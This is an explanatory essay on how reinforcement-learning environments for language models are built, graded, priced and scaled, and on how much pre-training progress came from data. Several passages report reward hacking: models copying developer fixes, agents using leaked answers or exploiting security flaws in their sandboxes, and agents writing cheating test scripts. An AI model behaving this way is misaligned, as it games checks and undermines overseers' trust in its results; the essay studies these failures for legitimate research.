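N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. When a company divides its compute optimally between size and data, the two fractions are similar in size. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first fraction, so the second could grow about 1.8-fold without raising the error. With the paper's β of 0.28, the model would then need only about an eighth of the data. Patel rounds this to a tenth, which is still far from human efficiency. The formula covers text prediction in pre-training, so it doesn't rule out larger gains when a trained model learns a new skill. But it suggests that most of the improvement would have to come from better learning methods.

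Better methods would help less with knowledge that nobody has written down. They would make small sources worth using, and a few dozen labelled slides from one laboratory might be enough. But the model would still need access to those slides or to a biologist who has the knowledge. If neither was available, it would have to learn by running its own experiments.

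## Reinforcement-learning environments and what makes one useful

Greenblatt gives practice environments more credit for recent progress than expert data. A single coding task shows how such an environment works.

### The parts of a coding task

Suppose an open-source calendar library gives the wrong date when someone adds a year to 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a developer fixes it and adds some tests. An AI company can turn this episode into a training task with four parts:

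- The starting state is a copy of the project as it stood just before the fix, on a virtual computer with the right software installed.
- The permitted actions are whatever the model can do on that computer, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.
- The prompt is the text of the bug report, with an instruction to fix the problem.
- The grader is a program that runs two sets of tests on the finished code. One set failed because of the bug and should now pass. The other set passed before and should still pass.

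SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects, uses the same two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI. Barber and Denain define the environment as the starting state and the actions, and the task as the prompt and the grader, though they note that usage varies. A coding environment often contains a single task, while a simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds.

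Most bug fixes don't make usable tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public collection that started from 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the real fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. These checks show that a solution exists and that the tests can detect the bug, but a wrong fix might still pass them.

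### From attempts to a better model

Suppose the model attempts the calendar task eight times, each time from a fresh copy. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token with some randomness. Two attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0.

Training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the usual formula:

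advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing attempt has −0.58. Training then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. A cap limits how much one batch can change the model. For each training step, DeepSeek made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in all.

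Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a passing attempt included a long detour through the wrong file, training makes that detour more likely too. This tends to average out over many attempts, because detours also turn up in attempts that fail. Practice therefore uses a lot of computation to recover information that an expert could have given straight away in a good correction.

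Practice can still improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. During training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's view that expert demonstrations matter less than Patel thinks, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer. But people had written much of the text the underlying model first learned from, and the training questions came with known answers.

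Barber and Denain report that one good attempt is enough to serve as a demonstration for later training, but reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores.

### Why difficulty matters

If every attempt in a group passes, every reward equals the mean of 1, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The same happens if every attempt fails. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the pass rate. With 64 attempts, a task with a 2% pass rate has about a 73% chance of producing a success, but one with a 0.1% pass rate has only about a 6% chance.

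Tasks can also be too easy. The table gives the chance that a group contains both a pass and a fail, which lets the model learn from that group.

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% | 72% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model never solves, because it may become able to solve them later in training. But a task with no successes could be impossible, so a seller may need a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

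The same task can be too hard for one model, useful for the next and too easy for the one after that, so a company's collection of tasks becomes less useful as its models improve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model ended up better if they stopped giving it problems it already solved at least 90% of the time.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built environments that stay useful as the model improves, because they generate new problems and adjust their difficulty. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. When it gets 90% of the hardest current problems right, the lists get longer. In a version limited to short lists, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped learning. When the lists varied widely in length from the start, too few were at the right difficulty for the model, and it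 learned more slowly.

### What a task costs

Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, but especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000 in rare cases, according to Barber and Denain. A company may also pay for the copied website or program in which the tasks take place. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the workplace messaging program Slack. If 300 tasks shared the Slack copy, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights make a deal roughly four to five times as expensive.

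The company then has to pay for the attempts. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written by Mechanize's founders, estimates that this will cost $2,400 per task around August 2026. It assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. A group of 64 attempts then costs $480, and using the task five times across research and production runs brings the total to $2,400.

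Including its purchase price, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The $2,000 task therefore needs to be only about 1.7 times as useful to be worth buying, even though its price is ten times as high. If all the $2,000 tasks work and models learn nothing from broken ones, the $200 tasks are the worse buy once more than about 41% of them are broken.

Mechanize sells such expensive tasks, and the result depends on the assumptions behind it. Erdil and colleagues cite *DeepSeek-R1* for the group size of 64, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives 16. With 16 attempts, the computation costs $600, and the more expensive task has to be 3.25 times as useful. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. It measures the income a company gives up by using its chips for training instead of selling output, so it would be too high for a company with idle chips.

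Even so, the argument gets stronger as attempts get longer. Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average attempt in 2025 was around 100,000 tokens long, and thought transcripts were growing fivefold a year. At the 2025 length, the more expensive task would have to be 3.6 times as useful as the cheaper one, even with 64 attempts. Longer attempts also make difficulty matter more. At $7.50 an attempt, one success costs $375 on average if the model passes 2% of the time, and $7,500 if it passes 0.1% of the time.

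### When a high score is wrong

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets a high score, including methods that nobody intended. A model might find the answer to the calendar task online, or look through the project's later history and copy the developer's fix. Getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. If the model copies the fix in 2% of its attempts and works out a fix itself in 0.1%, about 20 of every 21 successes are copies, and training mostly teaches it to copy.

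Barber and Denain's interviewees said robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One founder said that a grader needs many rounds of checking before it is secure. Using a model as the grader adds another weakness, because the model being trained can learn what the grader tends to score highly. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided model graders for reasoning tasks. It did use models to score general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training on those scores could lead to reward hacking.

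A grader can also be incomplete even when the model doesn't try to cheat. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written code changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three Python projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

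After this adjustment, the maintainers still rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one try with no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The study examined a benchmark, but training environments often use the same kind of grader. If the same proportions held in training, about half the rewards would go to changes that a maintainer would reject. Many of those changes would teach the model something about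 fixing bugs, but the tests wouldn't reward it for writing code that other people can maintain.

Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a developer writes tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. In the calendar example, the report might not specify whether a year after 29 February is 28 February or 1 March. If the developer chose 28 February, a reasonable solution that used 1 March would fail the tests, and training would discourage good work.

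Tests therefore still need expert judgement, because someone has to notice when they leave out maintainability or require an arbitrary choice. But fixing the grader, unlike correcting a single answer, makes scores more accurate for every later attempt.

### Are environments the limit?

Kourabi and Patel observe that companies could draw on the whole internet for pre-training but have to construct most reinforcement-learning tasks from scratch. Barber and Denain argue that without varied, sound tasks, much of any extra computation would go to waste, and they call creating tasks a key bottleneck. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving from model size to the supply of experience.

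*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* also notes that people use "environment scaling" to mean several things. A company can collect more attempts at its existing tasks, add tasks that follow the same rules, or build settings with new rules. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest these approaches have quite different effects.

More practice on the same tasks brings diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they found that performance on new problems of the same kind follows this curve:

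R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the computation spent so far, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value the team reports for its best method, a company gets 80% of the possible gain at twice M and 94% at four times M. Doubling again uses as much computation as all the earlier training but only raises the gain to 98%. The curve was reliable enough for the team to predict the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half.

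The ceiling, A, is the pass rate a company would reach with unlimited computation and no new data. It can rise without new tasks. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same problems, and a larger model overtook the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. A company whose training has levelled off may therefore need a better method or a bigger model instead of more tasks.

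Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the number of tasks. With 6,000 mathematics problems, their model kept benefiting as they raised the number of attempts at each problem to 512, but going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. With 500 problems, the benefit peaked at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model did worse on new problems because it had overfitted to the training problems.

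Their results also show that it helps to include problems of varying difficulty. A model that trained only on very hard problems became much worse at easier ones. Making half the problems easier largely prevented this, but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

Within one subject, though, a company may need fewer tasks than these results suggest. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of mathematics practice the same but repeated fewer distinct problems more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, while repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. On this evidence, a company that lost three quarters of its mathematics problems could use each remaining problem four times with little loss in performance. Greenblatt makes a similar claim about losing two doublings of expert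 data, but for a much wider range of material.

The same models improved only marginally at programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. So repeating mathematics problems can make up for a shortage of them, but not for a lack of practice in other subjects.

Training on more environments seems to help models handle unfamiliar ones. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, then tested them on 50 unseen ones. Each larger training set gave better results. The number of problems can't explain this, because a single environment can generate as many as needed.

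In one experiment, a small model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on 400 new environments raised the score by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, over 20 times as much improvement per hour. Some of this advantage may come from the environments' adjustable difficulty and not only from their variety.

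Training on programming problems shows a similar pattern. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. The model trained on the smaller, artificial set did better on mathematics benchmarks and was more likely to find at least one correct answer in ten tries on new programming problems.

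Variety can also include the software around the model. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that developers have added tasks and settings but often kept the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. A model trained with only one harness may learn habits that fail with another.

Environments therefore limit reinforcement learning, but a shortage of new kinds of practice, which Forethought calls a gap in coverage, matters more than the total number of tasks. The evidence is strongest for small models and problems with exact answers. Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments, for example, contain puzzles, algorithms and mathematics, and their main comparison used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Leading laboratories already train on many kinds of work, so another 400 environments might help their models less.

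The results also complicate Mechanize's case for expensive tasks. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would move away from program-generated tasks because they are less varied and less informative. Zeng and colleagues wrote generators instead of individual problems, and got both variety and an unlimited supply. But they built all 400 generators by hand, and there is no simple way to make a legal memo or a research plan harder, as there is with sorting, where a program can lengthen the list.

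## What limits the supply of environments: experts, design knowledge or AI labour

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 generators by hand, and after that a program could produce as many practice problems as they wanted. Their effort went into each new kind of task, while further tasks of the same kind cost almost nothing. A collection of legal memos would be very different if a lawyer had to write and check every one. Whether a shortage of environments amounts to a shortage of experts therefore depends on how much expert time each additional task takes:

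expert hours per task = S/k + v

Here S is the time experts spend setting up a new kind of task, k is the number of tasks that setup produces, and v is the time experts spend checking each one. Suppose S is 40 hours and v is half an hour. A single task then takes 40.5 hours of expert time, but a hundred tasks of the same kind take 0.9 hours each. However many tasks software generates, expert time per task can't fall below half an hour, so 1,000 expert hours can't produce more than 2,000 tasks. If models could reliably check 19 of every 20 tasks, v would fall to an average of a minute and a half, and the limit would rise to 40,000 tasks.

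If k stays small or v stays large, Patel is right that environments depend on experts. Greenblatt is right only if AI labour raises k and lowers v.

### From a skill to a finished task

The first step is choosing the skill, and people still mostly do this. One of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed said that a very heavy user of a coding assistant may be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. Another wanted people who know how customers use the tools. This is the design knowledge Greenblatt has in mind, and a professional qualification doesn't guarantee it.

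Ordinary use of a model can also show which skills it lacks. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how employees and outside partners use the company's latest model in their daily work and volunteer records of that use. Software then turns the failures into environments, with imitations of the business tools involved, so that the model can practise what it got wrong. The people who supply the records don't have to design anything.

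The next step is to build the setting. For programming tasks, AI agents can now install the software and get the project running. Imitation websites are harder to get right. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people let a model write the site and hardly check it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments that a language model had built without further checks. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by a model left many such faults in place. Models learned better in environments that had passed a more thorough check, since a failed attempt there was more likely to be the model's own mistake.

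Experts matter more in writing the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this work than skill in machine learning. But experts don't have to write every task. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, experts reviewed realistic scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and software turned them into environments and many-step tasks. The developers then used the same software to make game-development tasks. In the formula, the experts' review is part of S, and the software raises k.

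Each task also needs a grader. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) calls this the bottleneck in building environments by hand, because every environment needs its own rules for deciding whether the agent took the right actions. Its system uses three AI agents: the first breaks a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks" into items a program can check, the second writes the environment, and the third looks for contradictions, such as a task that asks for tomorrow's emails. If the environment fails, the system retries up to three times before dropping the task. This works for emails because a program can check which ones the agent sent. For a legal memo, the grader needs a rubric, and the best automatic method in *RubricBench* recovered only about half of the criteria people had written.

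A builder then has to check whether a model can cheat. In DeepSeek's latest system, several agents attempt each new programming task, and another agent checks their attempts for errors and loopholes. A repair agent fixes the problems, and the task goes through the checks again. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports frequent attempted reward hacking during training. Some agents found answers that had leaked through a service for downloading software, and others exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the computer they were running on. DeepSeek now blocks such attempts by restricting what each agent can access, which protects many tasks at once.

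Calibrating difficulty is the easiest step to automate, because a company can run the model and count its successes. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) goes further and rewrites each starting task according to the current model's ability. With 100 finished environments for each method, it beat the best fixed recipe by 2.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.1 on another.

Models can help with every step of building an environment, but doing the whole job alone is harder. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help at only 29% of research jobs that involved building environments.

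### What the people who build environments say

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu and colleagues at Mechanize describe both experts' tacit knowledge and good RL environments as "the bottleneck". Both can be true if environments are how experts' knowledge gets into a model. Their example is an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running. A simple test can show that a system works today, but a good environment would also have to reward a design that survives the failure of one part, resists attack and copes with ten times the traffic.

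Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, also thinks experts are scarce. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. This work requires red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that a company that works too fast will "just produce slop", but he said this could eventually change. Security may also be an extreme case, because a model learns little from an attack it can already resist, so the company keeps needing people who can invent new ones.

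One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain almost the opposite, that experts are fairly easy to find and the hard part is managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies said that contractors need motivation, and that the company has to make sure they do the work themselves and don't hand it to a language model. If buyers struggle to tell a model's work from an expert's, the model's work may already be good enough for some tasks, or the buyers' checks may be too weak to detect what is missing.

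Mechanize, Trajectory Labs and the founder all sell environments. Mechanize and Trajectory Labs gain if customers believe experts are scarce, and a company that sells quality control gains if they believe quality is hard to achieve. Greenblatt has no such product to sell, but he doesn't work at a laboratory that trains frontier models, and he presents his view as his "sense". He said on the Dwarkesh podcast that AIs are pretty good at making environments "given some sense of what the thing should be". For now, a person usually decides what the environment should be.

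McIntyre, the founder and Greenblatt give no figures for expert hours per task, and they may be describing different parts of the work. McIntyre is concerned with finding the few people who can set up a new kind of task. The founder is concerned with checking, which grows with the number of tasks. Greenblatt is considering how many tasks AI labour can produce once people know what to ask for.

Some companies are also moving the work in-house. According to Barber and Denain, they want to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their priorities secret, and they already employ experts in some fields. AI research is one of those fields, so McIntyre's difficulty in hiring specialists should matter less for the self-improvement loop than for most other work. However, the researchers who build environments have less time for research.

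### Environments nobody wrote by hand

The largest published collection comes from *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a software project. They kept about a million that were a manageable size and came with tests, giving priority to those linked to a report of the problem. For each one, an AI agent tried to install the project and write a script that failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code. It succeeded 75.9% of the time. After adding a further batch that had no linked report, the team had 807,693 environments, 38 times as many as SWE-rebench, from almost 53,000 projects.

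Some agents cheated at building too. Their scripts searched the code for the text of the correction instead of running the program. Such a script can distinguish the old version from the new one, but it would reject any other correct solution. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to succeed on 85% of a set of test cases, but about one in twelve of those successes was a cheat. Chen and colleagues added a detector that rejects these scripts while the agent is still working. They also trained a cheaper model on successful building attempts that didn't involve cheating, and it scored 78.4%, slightly above Opus's 77.8%. Building an environment is thus partly a verifiable task, and models can improve at it with practice. DeepSeek similarly trains its own model to write tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls this ability "far from perfect".

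The Qwen team's checks miss some vague task descriptions and some tests that don't match the description. A model that judges each task's quality agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time, so it would misjudge roughly one task in five.

Even with these faults, the environments were useful for training. Chen and colleagues removed anything that overlapped with their benchmarks, then used reinforcement learning to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a test of bug fixes in several programming languages from about 32% to 42%. In another experiment, they trained a model on 500,000 successful attempts by a larger Qwen model. Its score rose from about 31% to over 46% on the same test, and from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the improvement in this experiment probably came from imitating the larger model.

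*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used an AI agent to build new environments instead of relying only on existing software. The agent received a category such as travel planning, gathered data from the internet and wrote tools for searching it. It then invented a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the programs until they agreed, then made the task harder. In one finished example, a traveller wants a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, and the second day's spending limit depends on the price of the hotel. Such a trip takes a long search to find but is quick to check.

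DeepSeek kept only the tasks its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that had created them solved 12% at the first try, and GPT-5 solved 62%. Reinforcement learning on these artificial tasks alone substantially improved DeepSeek's model on three outside tests of tool use. A version trained only on real search and programming environments showed no such improvement.

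The same approach can produce simple research tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine-learning topics, match them to public datasets, and write a basic solution and a scoring program for each. No suitable dataset existed for 86 topics, and 359 more failed after repeated repairs, which left 555 tasks. Three small Qwen models trained on GPT-5's better attempts improved by 5.7% to 9.1% on a separate test of research engineering.

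However, their check shows only that a task runs and returns a score. GPT-5 never improved on the basic solution in 195 of the 555 tasks. Someone would have to inspect those tasks to tell whether they are hard, which may make them the most valuable, or whether they leave no room for improvement.

Tasks like these can be very cheap to make. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generated 3,300 environments from mechanisms with known solutions, for one to three cents each in model fees. About two thirds passed the checks on the first attempt. The human-made tasks that laboratories buy usually cost at least 6,000 times as much. But the fees exclude the time researchers spent designing the method, and a mechanism with a known solution is a much easier starting point than a lawyer's job.

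### What people still supplied

Two earlier systems show how little new human work a programming task can require. *SWE-smith* (2025) created 50,000 tasks by putting bugs into 128 existing software projects. A model fine-tuned on these tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. *Absolute Zero* (2025) used no existing projects. A pretrained model wrote small programs and inputs for them, and a computer ran each program to find the correct output. The model then practised on puzzles made from the programs, inputs and outputs. People still contributed the text from which the model had first learned to program.

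| System | Human-made material | How it checks an answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | The original training text | Running the program |
| *SWE-smith* | 128 software projects | The projects' tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Code changes, with their problem reports and tests | Developers' tests or tests written by an agent |
| Cai and colleagues | Public datasets | A scoring program written by GPT-5 |
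| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general tasks | Data from the internet | A program written by an agent |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Work records, failure reports and public code | Tests designed and inspected by agents |

All of these systems depend on things people made, so they are not evidence that a model could manage without human knowledge. But most of that material already existed or was a by-product of ordinary work, and experts did not have to write each task. This is strong evidence that the number of experts needed does not have to grow in proportion to the number of environments, at least in programming and in tasks that a program can check.

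Existing material can run out, though. Chen and colleagues searched five years of public code changes and could use only about 3% of what they found. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) works around one limit, missing tests, by having an agent write them when the original programmers didn't. That makes more code usable, but it replaces human judgement about what counts as correct with a model's.

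There is much less evidence about work that is hard to verify. DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve and easy to verify, and most of the other systems rely on running code. For a legal memo, k might rise a lot, because a model can invent thousands of fictional clients. But v would stay high as long as a lawyer had to decide whether each rubric rewarded good advice.

### Greenblatt's two pipelines

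Greenblatt proposes an experiment comparing today's methods with very few experts to 2024 methods with a great many. This would test his view more directly, but it changes both the methods and the number of experts, so it can't show how the two interact.

Suppose a laboratory ran all four combinations and got these invented scores:

| | Few experts | Many experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 methods | 20 | 30 |
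| Today's methods | 35 | 60 |

Greenblatt compares 35 with 30, and that comparison would support him. But extra experts add 25 points under today's methods and only 10 under the old ones, so better methods would have made experts more valuable. Patel would then be right that a company gives up a lot by doing without them. If the bottom row were 55 and 60 instead, better methods would mostly replace experts. Distinguishing these cases requires all four numbers.

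Another problem, which Greenblatt conceded on the Dwarkesh podcast, is that Mythos might not be able to surpass itself. If Mythos trains a weaker model, it can pass on abilities it already has, including those it gained from experts, so a good result would show how easily a model can pass on expertise. But the self-improvement loop needs the new model to surpass the one that trained it. A fairer test would be to train the pre-trained version of Mythos using the pipeline with few experts and measure whether it surpasses the finished Mythos.

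The results of Cai and colleagues have the same weakness, since GPT-5 was far more capable than the small models it taught. The two larger students still improved when Qwen3-32B made the attempts instead of GPT-5, but Qwen3-32B was more than twice the size of either.

The experiment in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is closer to the evidence Greenblatt needs. A model that solved only 12% of its own tasks on the first try still wrote tasks that improved a model from the same family. This worked because a program checked the attempts, and writing that program was easier than solving the task. The Qwen team also trained its flagship in environments built by its small, cheap model, which had human-written code changes as correct solutions to build around. So a model can build useful environments without being better than the model it helps train, provided that something other than its own judgement can determine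 success.

### Would better environments speed up progress?

Greenblatt treated the source of environments as an open question in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). He thought the number of useful environments was limiting the growth of reinforcement learning, though he expected companies to catch up quickly. That growth would slow for lack of human labour if people mostly built the environments by hand, but could continue more easily if AI or ordinary programs generated them.

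He also suggested counting the computation AI uses to generate environments as part of training computation. On this view, automation turns a shortage of experts into a need for more chips. The newer systems fit this view. Cai and colleagues note that their supply of tasks grows with computing power rather than with the budget for human labelling, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that training came to require millions of simulated computers running at once.

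More environments don't necessarily speed up progress, however. Greenblatt disagreed with people who in 2025 expected a sudden jump once laboratories replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further similar improvements would be needed just to keep up the pace. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them. Redwood Research had pointed out that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, rose surprisingly smoothly even as the sources of progress changed.

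He didn't expect a sharp threshold at which AI starts to build its own environments either. Models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can do the whole job well, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He accepted that the process could in principle reinforce itself, but he doubted that this would speed up overall progress much. His later forecast of four or five years' progress in one year doesn't contradict this, because that year begins once AI can do all the work of AI research.

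The Qwen results give Greenblatt's argument some support. Alibaba's flagship model, trained with a collection 38 times the size of SWE-rebench, scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% in a comparison DeepSeek published two months earlier. The larger supply of public environments thus helped Alibaba stay close to its rivals, which may have had large private collections. DeepSeek attributes far more to environments. It used standard post-training methods for its September 2026 model and credited better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". DeepSeek's account strongly supports Greenblatt's emphasis on design knowledge and AI labour, but it doesn't show whether the gains came faster than before.

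METR found a faster pace at Anthropic and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But its estimate covers every use of AI in the company's research, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the acceleration came from using AI to build environments.

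## How much past progress came from data

Outsiders can't yet separate the causes of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but they can study older progress in pre-training because researchers have published the methods and text collections of earlier years. On the Dwarkesh podcast, Patel said he was running an experiment on this with Jerry Han, a college student, and asked Greenblatt to predict how the gains would split between data and algorithms. Greenblatt didn't give a number and said they first had to be careful about what they meant by "data".

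His caution was reasonable because "data" includes both text that a program selects from the web and solutions that specialists write, and only the solutions take specialists' time.

### Progress measured in computation

A better training method reaches the same result with less computation. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the computation falls. If the old method needs 900 units of computation to reach a certain score and the new one needs 300, the gain is 3. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2 and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

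The gain can depend on how much computation a company uses. In this invented example, the columns show the computation each method needs to reach a given score.

| Score | Old method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 800 |

Method A halves the computation needed at every level, so its gain is always 2. Method B's gain grows with the level, from 2 to 5 to 12.5. Researchers call A scale-independent and B scale-dependent. Because both gains start at 2, a small experiment couldn't distinguish them. If a company used method B throughout while raising its computation from 50 units to 800, its advantage over the old method would keep growing even though nobody had invented anything new.

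Researchers outside a laboratory can rarely run the old and new methods side by side, so they compare released models instead. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test, although both took about the same training computation. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter derives a gain of two to five times a year from this comparison. In such comparisons, "algorithmic progress" covers everything that computation can't explain, including better data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, likewise uses a single coefficient for combined progress in algorithms and data.

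The essay's preferred term is "software progress," and its guess for the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate doesn't divide the gain between algorithms and data. Patel and Han tried to measure that division directly.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected open model recipes and public text datasets that were state of the art at various points from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, specify the model's architecture, the training algorithm, and settings such as the learning rate. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer ones, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select the text most likely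 to improve a model.

Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Measuring how well each model predicted a fixed body of text would have favored models trained on similar text. Benchmark scores are noisier than measures of text prediction, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

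At the largest budget, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7. Patel and Han describe the first gain as 3.24 times the second. Gains of this kind multiply together, and the difference is smaller when they are counted in doublings. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9.

Patel and Han also report a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, which they got by directly comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. The newer pair was about 15 times as efficient, and the sixth root of 15 is 1.57. They did not multiply 12.0 by 3.7, which would give about 44, or 1.9 times a year over six years.

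So the two gains overlap when a company makes both changes. This is compatible with another of their results, that adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, because that result is about points on a test, not savings in computation. For the savings to multiply exactly, each extra point would have to require the same factor of extra computation at every score level, and on most tests it doesn't.

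Because of the overlap, the split between data and recipes also depends on which improves first. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair. If the data improves first, it accounts for a factor of 12 in the 15-fold gain, and the new recipe adds only a factor of 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7, and the data adds a factor of 4. Data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more when the recipe improves first.

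### How far the result reaches

Patel and Han's models were tiny. GPT-3's training used about 30,000 times as much computation as their largest runs, and they give two reasons to expect data's share of progress to be different at larger scales.

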